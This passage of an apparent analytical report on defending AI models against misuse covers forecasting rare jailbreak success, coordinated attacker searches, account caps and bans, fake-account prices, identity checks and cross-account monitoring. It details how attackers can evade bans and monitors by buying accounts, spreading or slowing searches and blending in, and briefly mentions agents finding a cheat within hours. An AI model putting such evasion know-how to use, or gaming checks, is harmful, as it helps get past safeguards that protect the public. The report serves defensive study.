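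The forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In 72% of cases the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth, so a minority must have been very far off. Of all the forecasts, 34% were too low. In a smaller experiment with actual sampled answers, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5. Even then, forecasts of whether the best request would succeed more than half the time were right in only 75% of cases.

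Estimating such low probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The results agreed with brute-force sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The researchers then used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the larger set was only a little more than twice the size of the smaller, and it probably contained other wordings of the same questions. The method requires the model's weights (the numbers that define the model), so an outside tester cannot use it.

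### When forecasts fail

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the most serious criticism of the straight-line method. The method works only if the line stays straight well beyond the sample and the sample includes the kinds of request that are most dangerous in use. Suppose one request in a hundred million belongs to a kind of attack that usually succeeds. Ten billion requests in real use will contain about a hundred of these. A test with a million requests will probably contain none, and extrapolating from the ordinary requests cannot reveal them.

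They tried the method on toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It was too low by a factor of about 60 in one example, which they chose because the error was large. Offensive words are a much milder failure than weapons advice, but the messages came from real users, whereas Jones and colleagues used requests written by a model.

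In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to the mildest kind of attack and used it to forecast the results of the others. The squared error more than quadrupled. Testers are in a similar position because they have samples of known attacks, but the attacker is looking for an unknown one.

Forecasts can also be too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that a different estimator overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. A tester cannot correct for both kinds of error with a fixed safety margin.

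Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures much rarer in a small artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret. They have not tried it on a model of more than 8 billion parameters or on a safety classifier.

All these forecasts assume that the attacker's requests come from a fixed distribution, and Jones and colleagues state that they studied attackers who do not adapt. The forecasts are therefore most useful as warnings. If a forecast predicts a breach within the attacker's budget, the classifier is unlikely to hold against an attacker who adapts, but a reassuring forecast applies only to attackers who do not.

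### What feedback and sharing add

Suppose the attacker improves with practice. The chance *p* starts at one in a million and doubles with every 10,000 requests the attacker learns from. A hundred agents send 1,000 requests each. If they work alone, no agent reaches 10,000 requests, so *p* never rises and their combined chance of a breach is about 10%, as in the first table. If they share results, they learn from all 100,000 requests. Their chance of a breach reaches 50% after about 61,000 requests and is above 99.9% by the end, when *p* has risen to about one in 2,000.

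The query budget is the same in both cases. The doubling rate is invented, and no attacker could keep it up indefinitely, but the example shows why a tester has to specify whether attackers share results as well as how many requests they can make.

A guessing game can separate the effect of feedback from the effect of sharing. A player has to find a hidden whole number between one and a million by asking yes-or-no questions. If the player can only ask about one number at a time, each "no" rules out a single number, and the search takes 500,000 questions on average. If the player can ask whether the hidden number is larger than some other number, each answer can rule out half of the remaining numbers, and 20 questions are enough.

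If 99 people play at once and each works alone, halving the range with every question, they all finish after 20 rounds and have asked 1,980 questions in total. If they share their answers, each player can ask about a different one of 99 evenly spaced numbers, and the first round cuts the million possibilities to 10,000. The second round leaves 100 and the third leaves one, after 297 questions in total, or three per player.

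In general, *k* players who share results divide the range by *k* + 1 each round. The next table covers teams of different sizes.

| Players who share | Rounds | Questions per player | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 2 | 1,998 |

If each round takes an hour, the 99 players finish in three hours instead of 20. A rule that stopped any account after five questions would stop all 99 players if they worked alone, but none of them if they shared results. The benefit of adding players soon shrinks, however. Going from 99 to 999 saves one round and takes almost seven times as many questions.

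The team's faster search takes 297 questions, about 15 times as many as a single player needs. If the team would rather avoid attention than finish quickly, the players can take turns. They then need only 20 questions in total and nobody asks more than one, but the search takes 20 rounds again. A coordinated group can therefore choose between a fast search and a less noticeable one, while a lone player has to put all 20 questions through one account.

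Sharing helps much less when failures reveal little. If 99 players guess single numbers, each in their own random order, the first success comes after about 10,000 rounds on average. If they divide the range so that no two players guess the same number, it comes after about 5,000. Sharing only doubles the speed of this blind search, but it cuts 20 rounds to three for the players who can halve the range.

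### Where the game misleads

Real requests have no single ordering that shows an attacker which way to move. A classifier compares a score with a threshold, but the attacker usually sees only whether the request went through. When one wording is flagged, the attacker learns very little about the others. Angell and colleagues tested rewordings that had nearly the same meaning, and some were still thousands of times more likely to succeed than the originals. An attacker therefore cannot expect to find a breach in 20 questions, or even to know how much of the range is left to search.

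In other ways the real search is easier than the game. There may be many breaches instead of one hidden number, and an attacker needs to find only one. An agent can also learn from a flagged request why it may have failed, which is more information than a bare "no". Real attackers therefore fall somewhere between blind guessing and halving, and finding out where takes experiments such as the UK AI Security Institute's automated test in 2026.

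The game also assumes that 99 players will ask 99 different questions. Agents built on the same model share the same training data, so they tend to try the same approaches, particularly if they start with the same instructions. Suppose a model can produce 200 distinct approaches, all equally likely. If 1,200 agents each pick one independently, they will cover practically all 200, and about 1,000 agents will repeat another agent's work. If the model can produce 1,000 approaches, the same number of agents will cover about 700.

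A shared record can stop agents from repeating one another, but it does not expand the range of approaches the model can generate. If only 200 approaches are available, 200 agents would do as well as 1,200. Repeating an approach can still help, because the assistant may answer the second time, but it helps less than trying a new one. Attackers and testers can both reduce the overlap by using several models. Testers can also compare the agents' logs and report how many distinct approaches they tried, which is more informative than the number of agents.

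Coordination also adds work and delay. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents sent an average of nearly 60 messages each. If each of 1,200 agents posts one result per round and reads everyone else's, the group reads more than 1.4 million messages per round. Summaries reduce the reading but lose detail. Agents that work in rounds also have to wait for the slowest one, and if they proceed without waiting, they act on old information.

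Sharing results also spreads errors. In the game, one false answer in the common record would send all 99 players, rather than just one, to the wrong part of the range. Real answers are less reliable than those in the game, because a request that fails once may succeed the next time. Agents therefore have to repeat some tries before they can trust a result, which uses part of the query budget.

Because of this overhead, a group's search power grows more slowly than its size, but only measurement can show how much more slowly. A tester could give groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same total number of requests, with and without a shared record, and compare how many requests each group needs to find its first breach. If a shared record makes no difference, either the flags carry little information or the agents are bad at using it. The tester should find out which, because a stronger attacker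 might be able to use information that these agents can't.

### One find can serve every attacker

In the game, every group has to find its own number, whereas the first group to find a universal jailbreak can give it to everyone else.

An attacker might need answers to ten questions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success per try. For an even chance of getting all ten, the attacker needs a 93% chance on each, which takes about 2.7 million tries per question, or 27 million in total. There might also be a universal jailbreak that is ten times harder to find, with a chance of one in ten million per try. An attacker who looks for that instead has an even chance of finding it after about seven million tries. Searching for the rarer universal jailbreak therefore takes fewer tries, and the advantage grows with the number of questions.

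Anyone who obtains the method, including the lone novice, can skip the search. The method may also work on other assistants. Panfilov and colleagues note that some strategies people discovered by hand worked well on many models.

For a universal jailbreak, the relevant query budget is the combined budget of everyone who is searching and willing to share or sell the result. If *p* is one in a million, a group that makes 800,000 requests has a 55% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten such unconnected groups succeeds is above 99.9%. A developer who tests against one such group at a time would underestimate the risk to the public, even if every test were accurate.

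## What limits on each account can and cannot stop

The formulas for search power assume that attackers send their whole query budget. A provider can reduce that budget with account limits, such as the daily caps and flag-based bans mentioned earlier.

### How caps and bans add up

A request cap limits how many requests an account can send in a day. The system rejects any requests above the cap and resets the count at the end of the day. The cap applies regardless of what the requests contain, so a busy customer reaches it as fast as an attacker does. As in the earlier query budget formula, *A* accounts with a cap of *r* requests each can send *A* × *r* requests a day.

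A ban rule counts flags instead. Each time the classifier flags a request or an answer, the system adds one to the account's total, and at *k* flags the provider closes the account. Together, *A* accounts can collect *A* × *k* flags before the last one closes. If the classifier flags a share *f* of an attacker's requests, each account lasts for about *k*/*f* requests, and a search of *Q* requests uses up about

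$$A \approx \frac{Q f}{k}$$

accounts. Waiting a day restores an account that has hit its cap, but a banned account needs a replacement.

The search in the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* provides real numbers for these formulas. It took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The institute used accounts exempt from bans and expects that repeated flags would have closed ordinary accounts, so $330 is the cost without enforcement.

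With a cap of 1,000 requests a day, a search that needs 660,000 requests would take 660 days with one account, 30 days with 22 accounts, and one day with 660. A cap alone therefore delays a person with one account by almost two years but barely affects someone with several hundred.

Bans have a much larger effect. If the classifier flags half the queries and the provider bans an account at its tenth flag, each account lasts for 20 requests and the search uses 33,000 accounts. That is more than the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies combined.

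| Price of a fresh account | Cost of 33,000 accounts | Multiple of the original $330 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $3,300 | 10 |
| $1 | $33,000 | 100 |
| $5 | $165,000 | 500 |
| $50 | $1.65 million | 5,000 |

Bans can make an attacker's search at least a hundred times as expensive, but only if a new account costs at least a dollar. If an account costs ten cents, bans make the search ten times as expensive, which would deter few serious attackers.

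The result also depends on the share of requests that the classifier flags, and half is only an assumption. If the classifier flagged one request in 100, each account would last 1,000 requests and the attacker would need 660 accounts instead of 33,000.

Slow enforcement has the same effect. If staff review flags once a day, in the evening, an account can keep sending requests until then. With a cap of 1,000, each account sends that many requests before the ban instead of 20, and 660 accounts are again enough. With a cap of 10,000, 66 accounts would be enough. The cap is valuable here because nothing else limits an account between its tenth flag and its ban.

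### What bans do to the three attackers

If half of all requests are flagged, the ten-flag rule limits the lone novice, who has one account, to 20 requests instead of 3,000. The funded group can send 6,000 requests from its 300 accounts instead of 800,000. If one request in a million succeeds, as in the earlier illustration, the group's chance of a breach falls from 55% to 0.6%. The large fleet can still send 400,000 requests from its 20,000 accounts, and its chance of a breach falls from near certainty to about 33%.

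But both groups can buy more accounts. The next table assumes they spend all their money on accounts and on requests at two cents each.

| Price of a fresh account | Requests the funded group can buy with $50,000 | Chance of a breach | Requests the large fleet can buy with $5 million | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | about 714,000 | 51% | about 71 million | nearly 100% |
| $5 | about 185,000 | 17% | about 19 million | nearly 100% |
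| $50 | about 20,000 | 2% | about 2 million | 86% |

Bans hardly change the funded group's chances of success when accounts cost $1 each, but nearly eliminate them at $50. The large fleet still has more than an 80% chance at $50. The table also leaves out anything the attackers learn during the attack, which would help them at every price.

### Why the provider cannot ban at the first flag

Banning at the first flag would raise the number of accounts in the example to 330,000. It would also ban most of the provider's customers, because at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day gets about nine false flags a year.

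Counting only the flags from the past week leads to fewer wrongful bans. A heavy user who sends 1,000 harmless requests a day gets an average of 3.5 false flags a week. If the flags arrive at random, the user reaches ten in about one week out of 300, which still means roughly a 16% chance of a wrongful ban over a year.

False flags cluster on certain users, though. Under Claude Fable 5's safety margin at launch, a biologist could have collected ten flags in a morning. A provider with a wide safety margin has to leave those flags out of the count or give them less weight, which lets attackers whose requests fall inside the margin keep their accounts for longer.

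### Password guessing and fake identities

Login systems have the same weakness. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, someone who attacks one account gets five guesses. But someone with a list of 10,000 usernames can try four common passwords on each, making 40,000 guesses without locking any account. Security specialists call this password spraying. In a related attack, credential stuffing, the attacker tries passwords stolen from one site on accounts at another. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) lists credential stuffing among the uses of botnets, networks of computers under one attacker's control.

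Password guessers attack other people's accounts and pay nothing for them, whereas someone searching for a breach in a classifier has to supply the accounts, so their price can be an obstacle. But each password opens only one account, while all of an AI provider's ordinary accounts may sit behind the same classifier, so whatever an attacker learns through one is useful on the rest.

The general argument comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central operator. Such a network is vulnerable if one participant can pose as many, which Douceur named a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). A computer in the network could require each newcomer to prove that it has resources, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still present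 at least ρ identities. If the checks take place at different times, the attacker can present an unlimited number of identities by reusing the same resources for each one.

Both results apply to sign-up checks. If a provider charges a dollar so that students can afford an account, an attacker with $33,000 can buy 33,000 accounts. A text-message check occupies a phone for a minute, after which the phone can be used for another check. A provider can refuse repeated use of a number, but it cannot stop the owner from spreading the number's cost by using it to open accounts on many other services.

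Douceur noted an exception for resources that the newcomer has to keep committed, such as disk space that the network keeps checking. The closest equivalent for an AI provider would be a deposit that customers get back unless they are banned. Most honest customers would get a $50 deposit back, while the attacker in the example would lose $1.65 million, unless the attacker paid with stolen cards.

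Otherwise, Douceur concluded, a network needs a trusted authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* accepts this but points out that he gave no method for ensuring each participant gets only one certificate. An AI provider is better placed than a peer-to-peer network because it runs the service and decides who gets an account. But it still depends on phone companies, banks or governments to tell it whether two customers are different people.

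### What a fresh account costs

The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to pass the text-message checks of more than 500 online platforms. The sellers use banks of SIM cards to receive the codes, then pass them to buyers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), in the year to July 2025 one verification cost an average of $0.26 with a US number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

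At 26 cents each, the 33,000 accounts in the example would cost about $8,600, or 26 times the cost of the original search. The real price is probably higher. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, a 26-cent verification costs about $1.24 per working account at the lower rate and 29 cents at the higher one. An account with an AI provider may also need a payment method, which is not included in the index's prices. The published averages are for services such as Amazon and TikTok, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of a Claude or ChatGPT account.

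Much of the difference between sellers comes from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap to buy by the thousand, but they often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms block them. A physical SIM looks like any other customer's. Prices are therefore highest where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID, averaging $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia.

An attacker can usually choose which country's phone numbers to use, so the relevant price is the lowest one among countries whose numbers the provider accepts. After Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, sellers withdrew Russian numbers but kept offering numbers from other countries. Supply is unlikely to be an obstacle, since sellers keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and Britain.

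Accounts with a better reputation cost more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found a site asking between £5 and €300 for Google advertising accounts that Google trusts more than new ones. Another site sold TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name check. These are asking prices, and some of the accounts may not work. If an AI account with a similar reputation cost €300, the accounts needed for the search in the example would cost almost €10 million.

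### What AI providers ask for

Providers' checks affect these prices. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* requires every new Claude user to receive a code by text message. Landlines and internet-based numbers do not qualify, and each number can verify up to three accounts. A seller could therefore spread the cost of a number over three accounts, but if the provider banned one, the shared number would lead it to the other two.

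According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, new ChatGPT users don't need to verify a phone number. OpenAI requires verification only when a customer creates a first API key. It accepts each number up to three times, according to its *How many times can I use the same phone number*, and refuses landlines and internet-based numbers because it associates them with fraud. Google's *Verify your account* describes a similar limit per number but doesn't give a figure.

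Identity documents are much harder to obtain in bulk, and OpenAI requires them for some of its products and models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, individuals must provide an original government ID and sometimes a selfie, and businesses must provide registration details and documents. One person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. Previously, in April 2025, the same ID could verify a new organization every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for certain capabilities and as part of routine platform monitoring.

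If every account required its own ID, an attacker who wanted 33,000 accounts would need the documents of 33,000 people, or 33,000 accounts that somebody else had verified. But OpenAI lets customers who fail its identity check keep the access they already have. The check protects only the access that requires it. It doesn't reduce the number of ordinary accounts, so an attacker can still use those to search for a way past the public model's classifier.

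OpenAI's Daybreak program lets approved customers do cybersecurity work that OpenAI's models would refuse to do for the public. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for everyone below the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Individuals must pass an identity check and have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Organizations apply separately and describe their professional use. OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

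The security key mainly protects an approved account from theft. Its login credential cannot leave the device, so anyone selling the account would normally have to hand over the key as well. OpenAI's check confirms the key's model but does not show that two accounts belong to different people.

With separate access tiers, a provider can keep a strict threshold for the public without blocking professionals, but testers then have two systems to examine. Attackers can reach the public tier through thousands of cheap accounts. Few will reach the tier for approved professionals, but its safeguards are weaker, and a single stolen account or dishonest user may be enough for an attack to succeed.

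### Whom account limits stop

Account limits work best against people with little money and no supplier of accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the search would exceed that budget if each new account cost about 90 cents. The novice could still afford the search if each account cost the average price of a US phone verification.

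Limits also slow attackers who can pay. A group that can open 1,000 accounts a day needs 33 days to go through 33,000 accounts. In that time it collects 330,000 flags and leaves the provider a record of phone numbers and payments, which cross-account monitoring can use. Clymer and colleagues also have a person review the worst cases and report them to the police. This may deter someone who signed up under their own name, but probably not a foreign group with bought accounts.

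Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how much protection bans add separately from the search for jailbreaks. Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the main test bans nobody. Instead, testers are told when they would have been banned, and a penalty is added to their time. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team cannot try. If replacing an account took three hours and a tester would have lost 30 accounts, the penalty would be 90 hours.

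Measuring a ban by the time an attacker loses suits a lone novice, because each ban interrupts the work. A coordinated group can have replacement accounts ready and lose almost no time. A tester who assumes such a group should also work out how much money each ban costs it, and should buy or commission price estimates for the provider's own accounts instead of relying on averages for social media.

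### What strict identity checks cost

A provider could respond to cheap accounts by requiring a passport from every customer, but customers would have to give up some privacy. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, stores ID images and selfies, and Anthropic views them on Persona's systems when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on them. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also lists templates of facial geometry, which some laws treat as biometric data. Adler and colleagues warn against systems that tie a person's legal identity to a complete record of their online activity. They point out that anonymity lets people under oppressive governments speak without fear of punishment.

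Some people cannot pass the checks at all. OpenAI accepts only physical documents from supported countries and rejects digital driving licences. Daybreak is not available in every region, so even a security researcher with good reasons cannot get the less restricted models where it is unavailable. Even a phone check can disrupt ordinary work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Why do we need phone number verification for enterprise codex accounts?*, clairebear1 complained that the limit per number was holding up a paying team's software development. An OpenAI representative replied that Business and Team users need the check but Enterprise users do not.

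Identity checks also go wrong. OpenAI has admitted to a technical fault in its verification for Daybreak Blue. It removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a complaint from 2025, says its writer was refused access even though Persona had verified the documents. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help pages give an error rate. Anthropic offers an appeal form for people who think it banned them wrongly.

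Strict identity checks make mistaken bans more serious. Without them, a wrongly banned customer can open another account, just as an attacker can. If the checks limit each person to one account, the customer is locked out until somebody corrects the mistake, but a well-funded attacker may still be able to buy another verified account.

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials to limit accounts per person without collecting names. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single digital credential. The credential produces a different pseudonym for each service the person signs up for. Signing up again for the same service produces the same pseudonym, so the service can refuse a second account, cap requests per person instead of per account, and keep out people it has banned. Neither the issuer nor other services can trace what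 the person does under that pseudonym, even if they pool their records.

With such a system, an attacker who wanted 33,000 accounts would need credentials from 33,000 people. Some people would surely rent theirs out, and the attacker would pay their price instead of the price of a SIM card. Appeals would still matter, because a wrongly banned person could not open a new account. Providers would also lose a source of evidence, since two companies could not use the credentials to tell that the same person was attacking both.

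## What monitoring across accounts can detect

Cross-account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in traffic pooled over many accounts. The UK AI Security Institute calls this batch-level monitoring and recommends it as a defense against searches like its own. An attacker who uses up 33,000 accounts at ten flags each generates 330,000 flags in total, even if each account looks unremarkable on its own.

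### Counting flags over all accounts

The simplest way to monitor across accounts is to count flags each day. Suppose a provider has a million accounts that each send 20 requests a day, and its classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Harmless users then cause 20,000 flags a day. Suppose also that this number usually varies by about 10%, or 2,000 flags, from day to day.

The next table adds the search from the worked example on bans, with 660,000 requests of which the classifier flags half.

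| Length of the search | Extra flags per day | Compared with the usual daily variation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 110,000 | 55 times as large |
| 30 days | 11,000 | 5.5 times as large |
| 330 days | 1,000 | half as large |

The three-day search is obvious because it raises the count to more than six times its normal level, while the increase from the 330-day search is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Pooling flags across accounts therefore forces the attacker to choose between searching quickly and avoiding detection. Buying more accounts does not help, because the total is the same whether the flags come from 100 accounts or 33,000.

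The count is less useful when the classifier misses more of the attackers' requests. The funded group's 800,000 requests over 30 days would add about 13,000 flags a day if the classifier flagged half of them, but fewer than 300 if it flagged one in 100.

A provider can make the count more sensitive by splitting it by topic. If 1,000 of the 20,000 daily false flags concern biology, an attacker who adds 1,000 biology flags doubles the biology count. But each added count can raise false alarms. A provider that watches 100 topics, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, should expect an average of one false alarm per day.

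Counting the accounts with two or more flags, instead of the total number of flags, can also help. If false flags arrive at random, about 200 of the million accounts will get two or more on the same day. An attacker with 500 accounts that each collect two flags would more than triple that count while hardly changing the total number of flags. In practice, the normal count would be higher than 200 because false flags cluster on people such as biologists.

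A jump in the count may mean that somebody is searching, but the provider can't tell from the count which accounts to investigate. To find those accounts, the provider has to look at what they have in common.

### Finding accounts that ask alike

Khilar tested how well a provider can find coordinated accounts from their requests alone, when the attacker has left no useful traces in payment, device or network data. The simulated attackers were copying a model, so their requests were harmless in themselves and would have triggered few flags.

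Khilar developed the monitors on a million messages that real people had sent to a chatbot over 56 weeks, treating each internet address as an account. Khilar then stopped changing the design and ran it once on data from 17 later weeks that had not been used in development. In each test, 50 accounts controlled by one attacker replaced 50 ordinary ones. The attacker's accounts sent about 1,640 requests a week in total, or about 33 each, which was typical of ordinary users.

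The monitor turns every request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for requests on similar topics. It summarises each account's requests and compares the summary with normal traffic from the previous four weeks. It looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group's score is higher than almost all the top scores from past weeks. The target was a false alarm in 1% of weeks, and the actual rate on the 17 weeks was about 2%.

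Cross-account monitors detected naive campaigns, which took all their requests from a collection of mathematics problems, in 86–100% of weeks. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns, although Khilar tested those monitors only on the development data. Other campaigns added natural requests to every account. Two of the three cross-account monitors missed all of these campaigns. The third, which discounts how strongly each account concentrates on a topic and checks whether the accounts move together, caught them in 50–96% of weeks, depending on the test.

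When one of the monitors fired on the development data, 94–100% of the accounts it picked out belonged to the attacker, but they were only 12–31% of the attacker's accounts. To ban the rest, human reviewers would have had to find them first.

Evading detection also made campaigns less useful to the attacker. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that evaded every monitor improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. This result rests on one small model and one mathematics test, and the differences were only a handful of problems out of 400.

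The biggest limitation is that the tests included few ordinary accounts. The 50 attacking accounts usually made up 14–50% of the total. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no monitor both kept false alarms rare and caught campaigns reliably. On a real platform, the share would be even lower. Among a million accounts, the funded group's 300 would be 0.03% and the large fleet's 20,000 would be 2%.

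In these larger crowds, the attacker's accounts together still scored high enough to raise an alarm, but the monitor no longer picked out the right accounts to score. Narrowing the set of accounts it considers should therefore help, and the flags raised during a search for a breach can be used to do this. In the 330-day search, the attacker sends 2,000 of about 20 million requests a day, or 0.01%, but about 5% of the flagged requests. Khilar did not test a monitor that looks only at flagged requests, but judging by these shares, a search for a breach should be easier to detect than a copying campaign of the same size.

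The preprint uses consumer chats rather than a provider's logs. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed, so the successes are less likely to have been chosen after the fact.

### The benign-coordination barrier

Students with the same homework send similar questions in the same week, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. A monitor that looks for unusually similar accounts will always find some. It can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of harmless users that week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. In one experiment, harmless groups that ran a standard mathematics test from several accounts set off the monitor about as often as copying campaigns did.

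The barrier leads to a simple bound. Suppose harmless groups that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. If the monitor catches the campaign with probability β, it must also raise an alarm with probability β when one of the harmless groups appears, because it has no way to tell them apart. These groups alone then cause false alarms in a share πβ of weeks. That share cannot exceed α, so

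$$\beta \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If α is 1% and lookalikes appear in one week out of ten, no monitor can catch the campaign in more than 10% of weeks. If lookalikes appear in one week out of 50, the limit rises to 50%.

A relay that forwards real customers' requests is the extreme case. Its traffic may look like that of users who are present every week. If it does, π is 1 and the monitor catches the relay no more often than it raises false alarms. Someone searching for a breach cannot imitate ordinary traffic so completely, because some of their requests must ask for harmful help.

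If the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, the provider can detect it by adding up evidence over time. For the best possible test, with independent weekly scores, the average number of weeks until an alarm is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

*D*, which statisticians call relative entropy, is the average evidence that a week provides during a campaign. It is calculated by dividing how likely each week's score is with the campaign by how likely it is without, then averaging the logarithm of this ratio over weeks with the campaign. For α = 1%, the alarm comes when the evidence adds up to about 4.6. That takes about nine weeks if *D* is 0.5, and about 92 weeks if the attacker blends in well enough to reduce *D* to 0.05.

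The formula also applies to daily flag counts. An extra 1,000 flags a day is half the usual variation of 2,000. If the variation follows a bell curve, *D* is half the square of that ratio, or 0.125 per day, and the alarm comes after about 37 days. By then the attacker has sent about 74,000 of the planned 660,000 requests. Monitoring over many days can therefore detect a search long before it ends, even if no single day's count reveals it.

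This assumes that false flags vary independently from day to day around a stable level, which is optimistic. If the provider's traffic grows by 5% during those weeks, harmless users add another 1,000 flags a day. In Khilar's data, a measure of how similarly ordinary accounts behaved roughly doubled between the development period and the later weeks. Thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%, so a provider has to keep measuring its own traffic.

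Repeating the test every week also makes a false alarm more likely over time. A quarter of Khilar's runs without a campaign had at least one false alarm within 16 weeks. A stricter version of one monitor kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, but it took three weeks instead of one to catch a naive campaign.

Three weeks would be much too slow against agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, which found a working cheat within four hours. A search that fast would probably show up in the flag count first, so a provider needs both kinds of monitor.

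### Using suspicion scores as well as topics

Khilar's monitors compare the topics of requests. Other researchers have added a score for how suspicious each request looks, first in monitors for single users. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) collected 50 dangerous biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models cannot answer. They then simulated attackers who obtain the answers in pieces, through requests that each look harmless.

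Their monitor is stateful, meaning it remembers earlier requests. For each user, it keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from all conversations and shows them together to a language model, which decides whether the user is harmful. With a large model as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. (The AUC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.) A smaller judge that the researchers trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

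Even the better monitor would be a poor basis for automatic bans. At a setting that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13–19% of the users it flagged were harmful. Scoring requests one at a time did much worse, with less than 2% of flags correct once harmful requests made up 1% or less of an attacker's traffic.

This benchmark assumes that the provider can link all of a user's requests to one stable identity. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could switch accounts, but argue that opening new ones costs money and that the switching may look unusual.

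A successor published a year later, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for the stable identity. The paper starts from a hacking campaign against about 30 targets, which Anthropic reported in 2025. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic discovered the campaign later by combining evidence from separate sessions. The researchers wanted a monitor that could combine such evidence during an attack.

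An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score. The system then computes an embedding of the request and places it in the nearest cluster of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from. The system keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. If the new request looks fairly suspicious, or if enough evidence from other sessions has built up in its cluster, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. Comparing a request with the centres of clusters is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request, so about 99% of traffic is hardly delayed.

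The researchers tested the monitor on hacking exercises that they had divided among accounts and disguised as ordinary software work. They mixed these with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
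| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |

Brown and colleagues report that the cross-account monitor is better in both settings, but that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. In the 330-day search, harmless requests outnumber the attacker's by about 10,000 to one, a far higher ratio than any in the table. Refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations would also be hard to accept, given that Anthropic's January 2026 classifier flagged 0.05% of requests in live traffic. A provider could instead send the suspicious clusters to human reviewers and refuse nothing automatically, but its response would be slower.

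Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as divided tasks, which is the result closest to a classifier search. Attackers developing a jailbreak reused variants of it from session to session, even after changing IDs, so their attempts fell into the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within one conversation also helped at first, but soon stopped making a difference.

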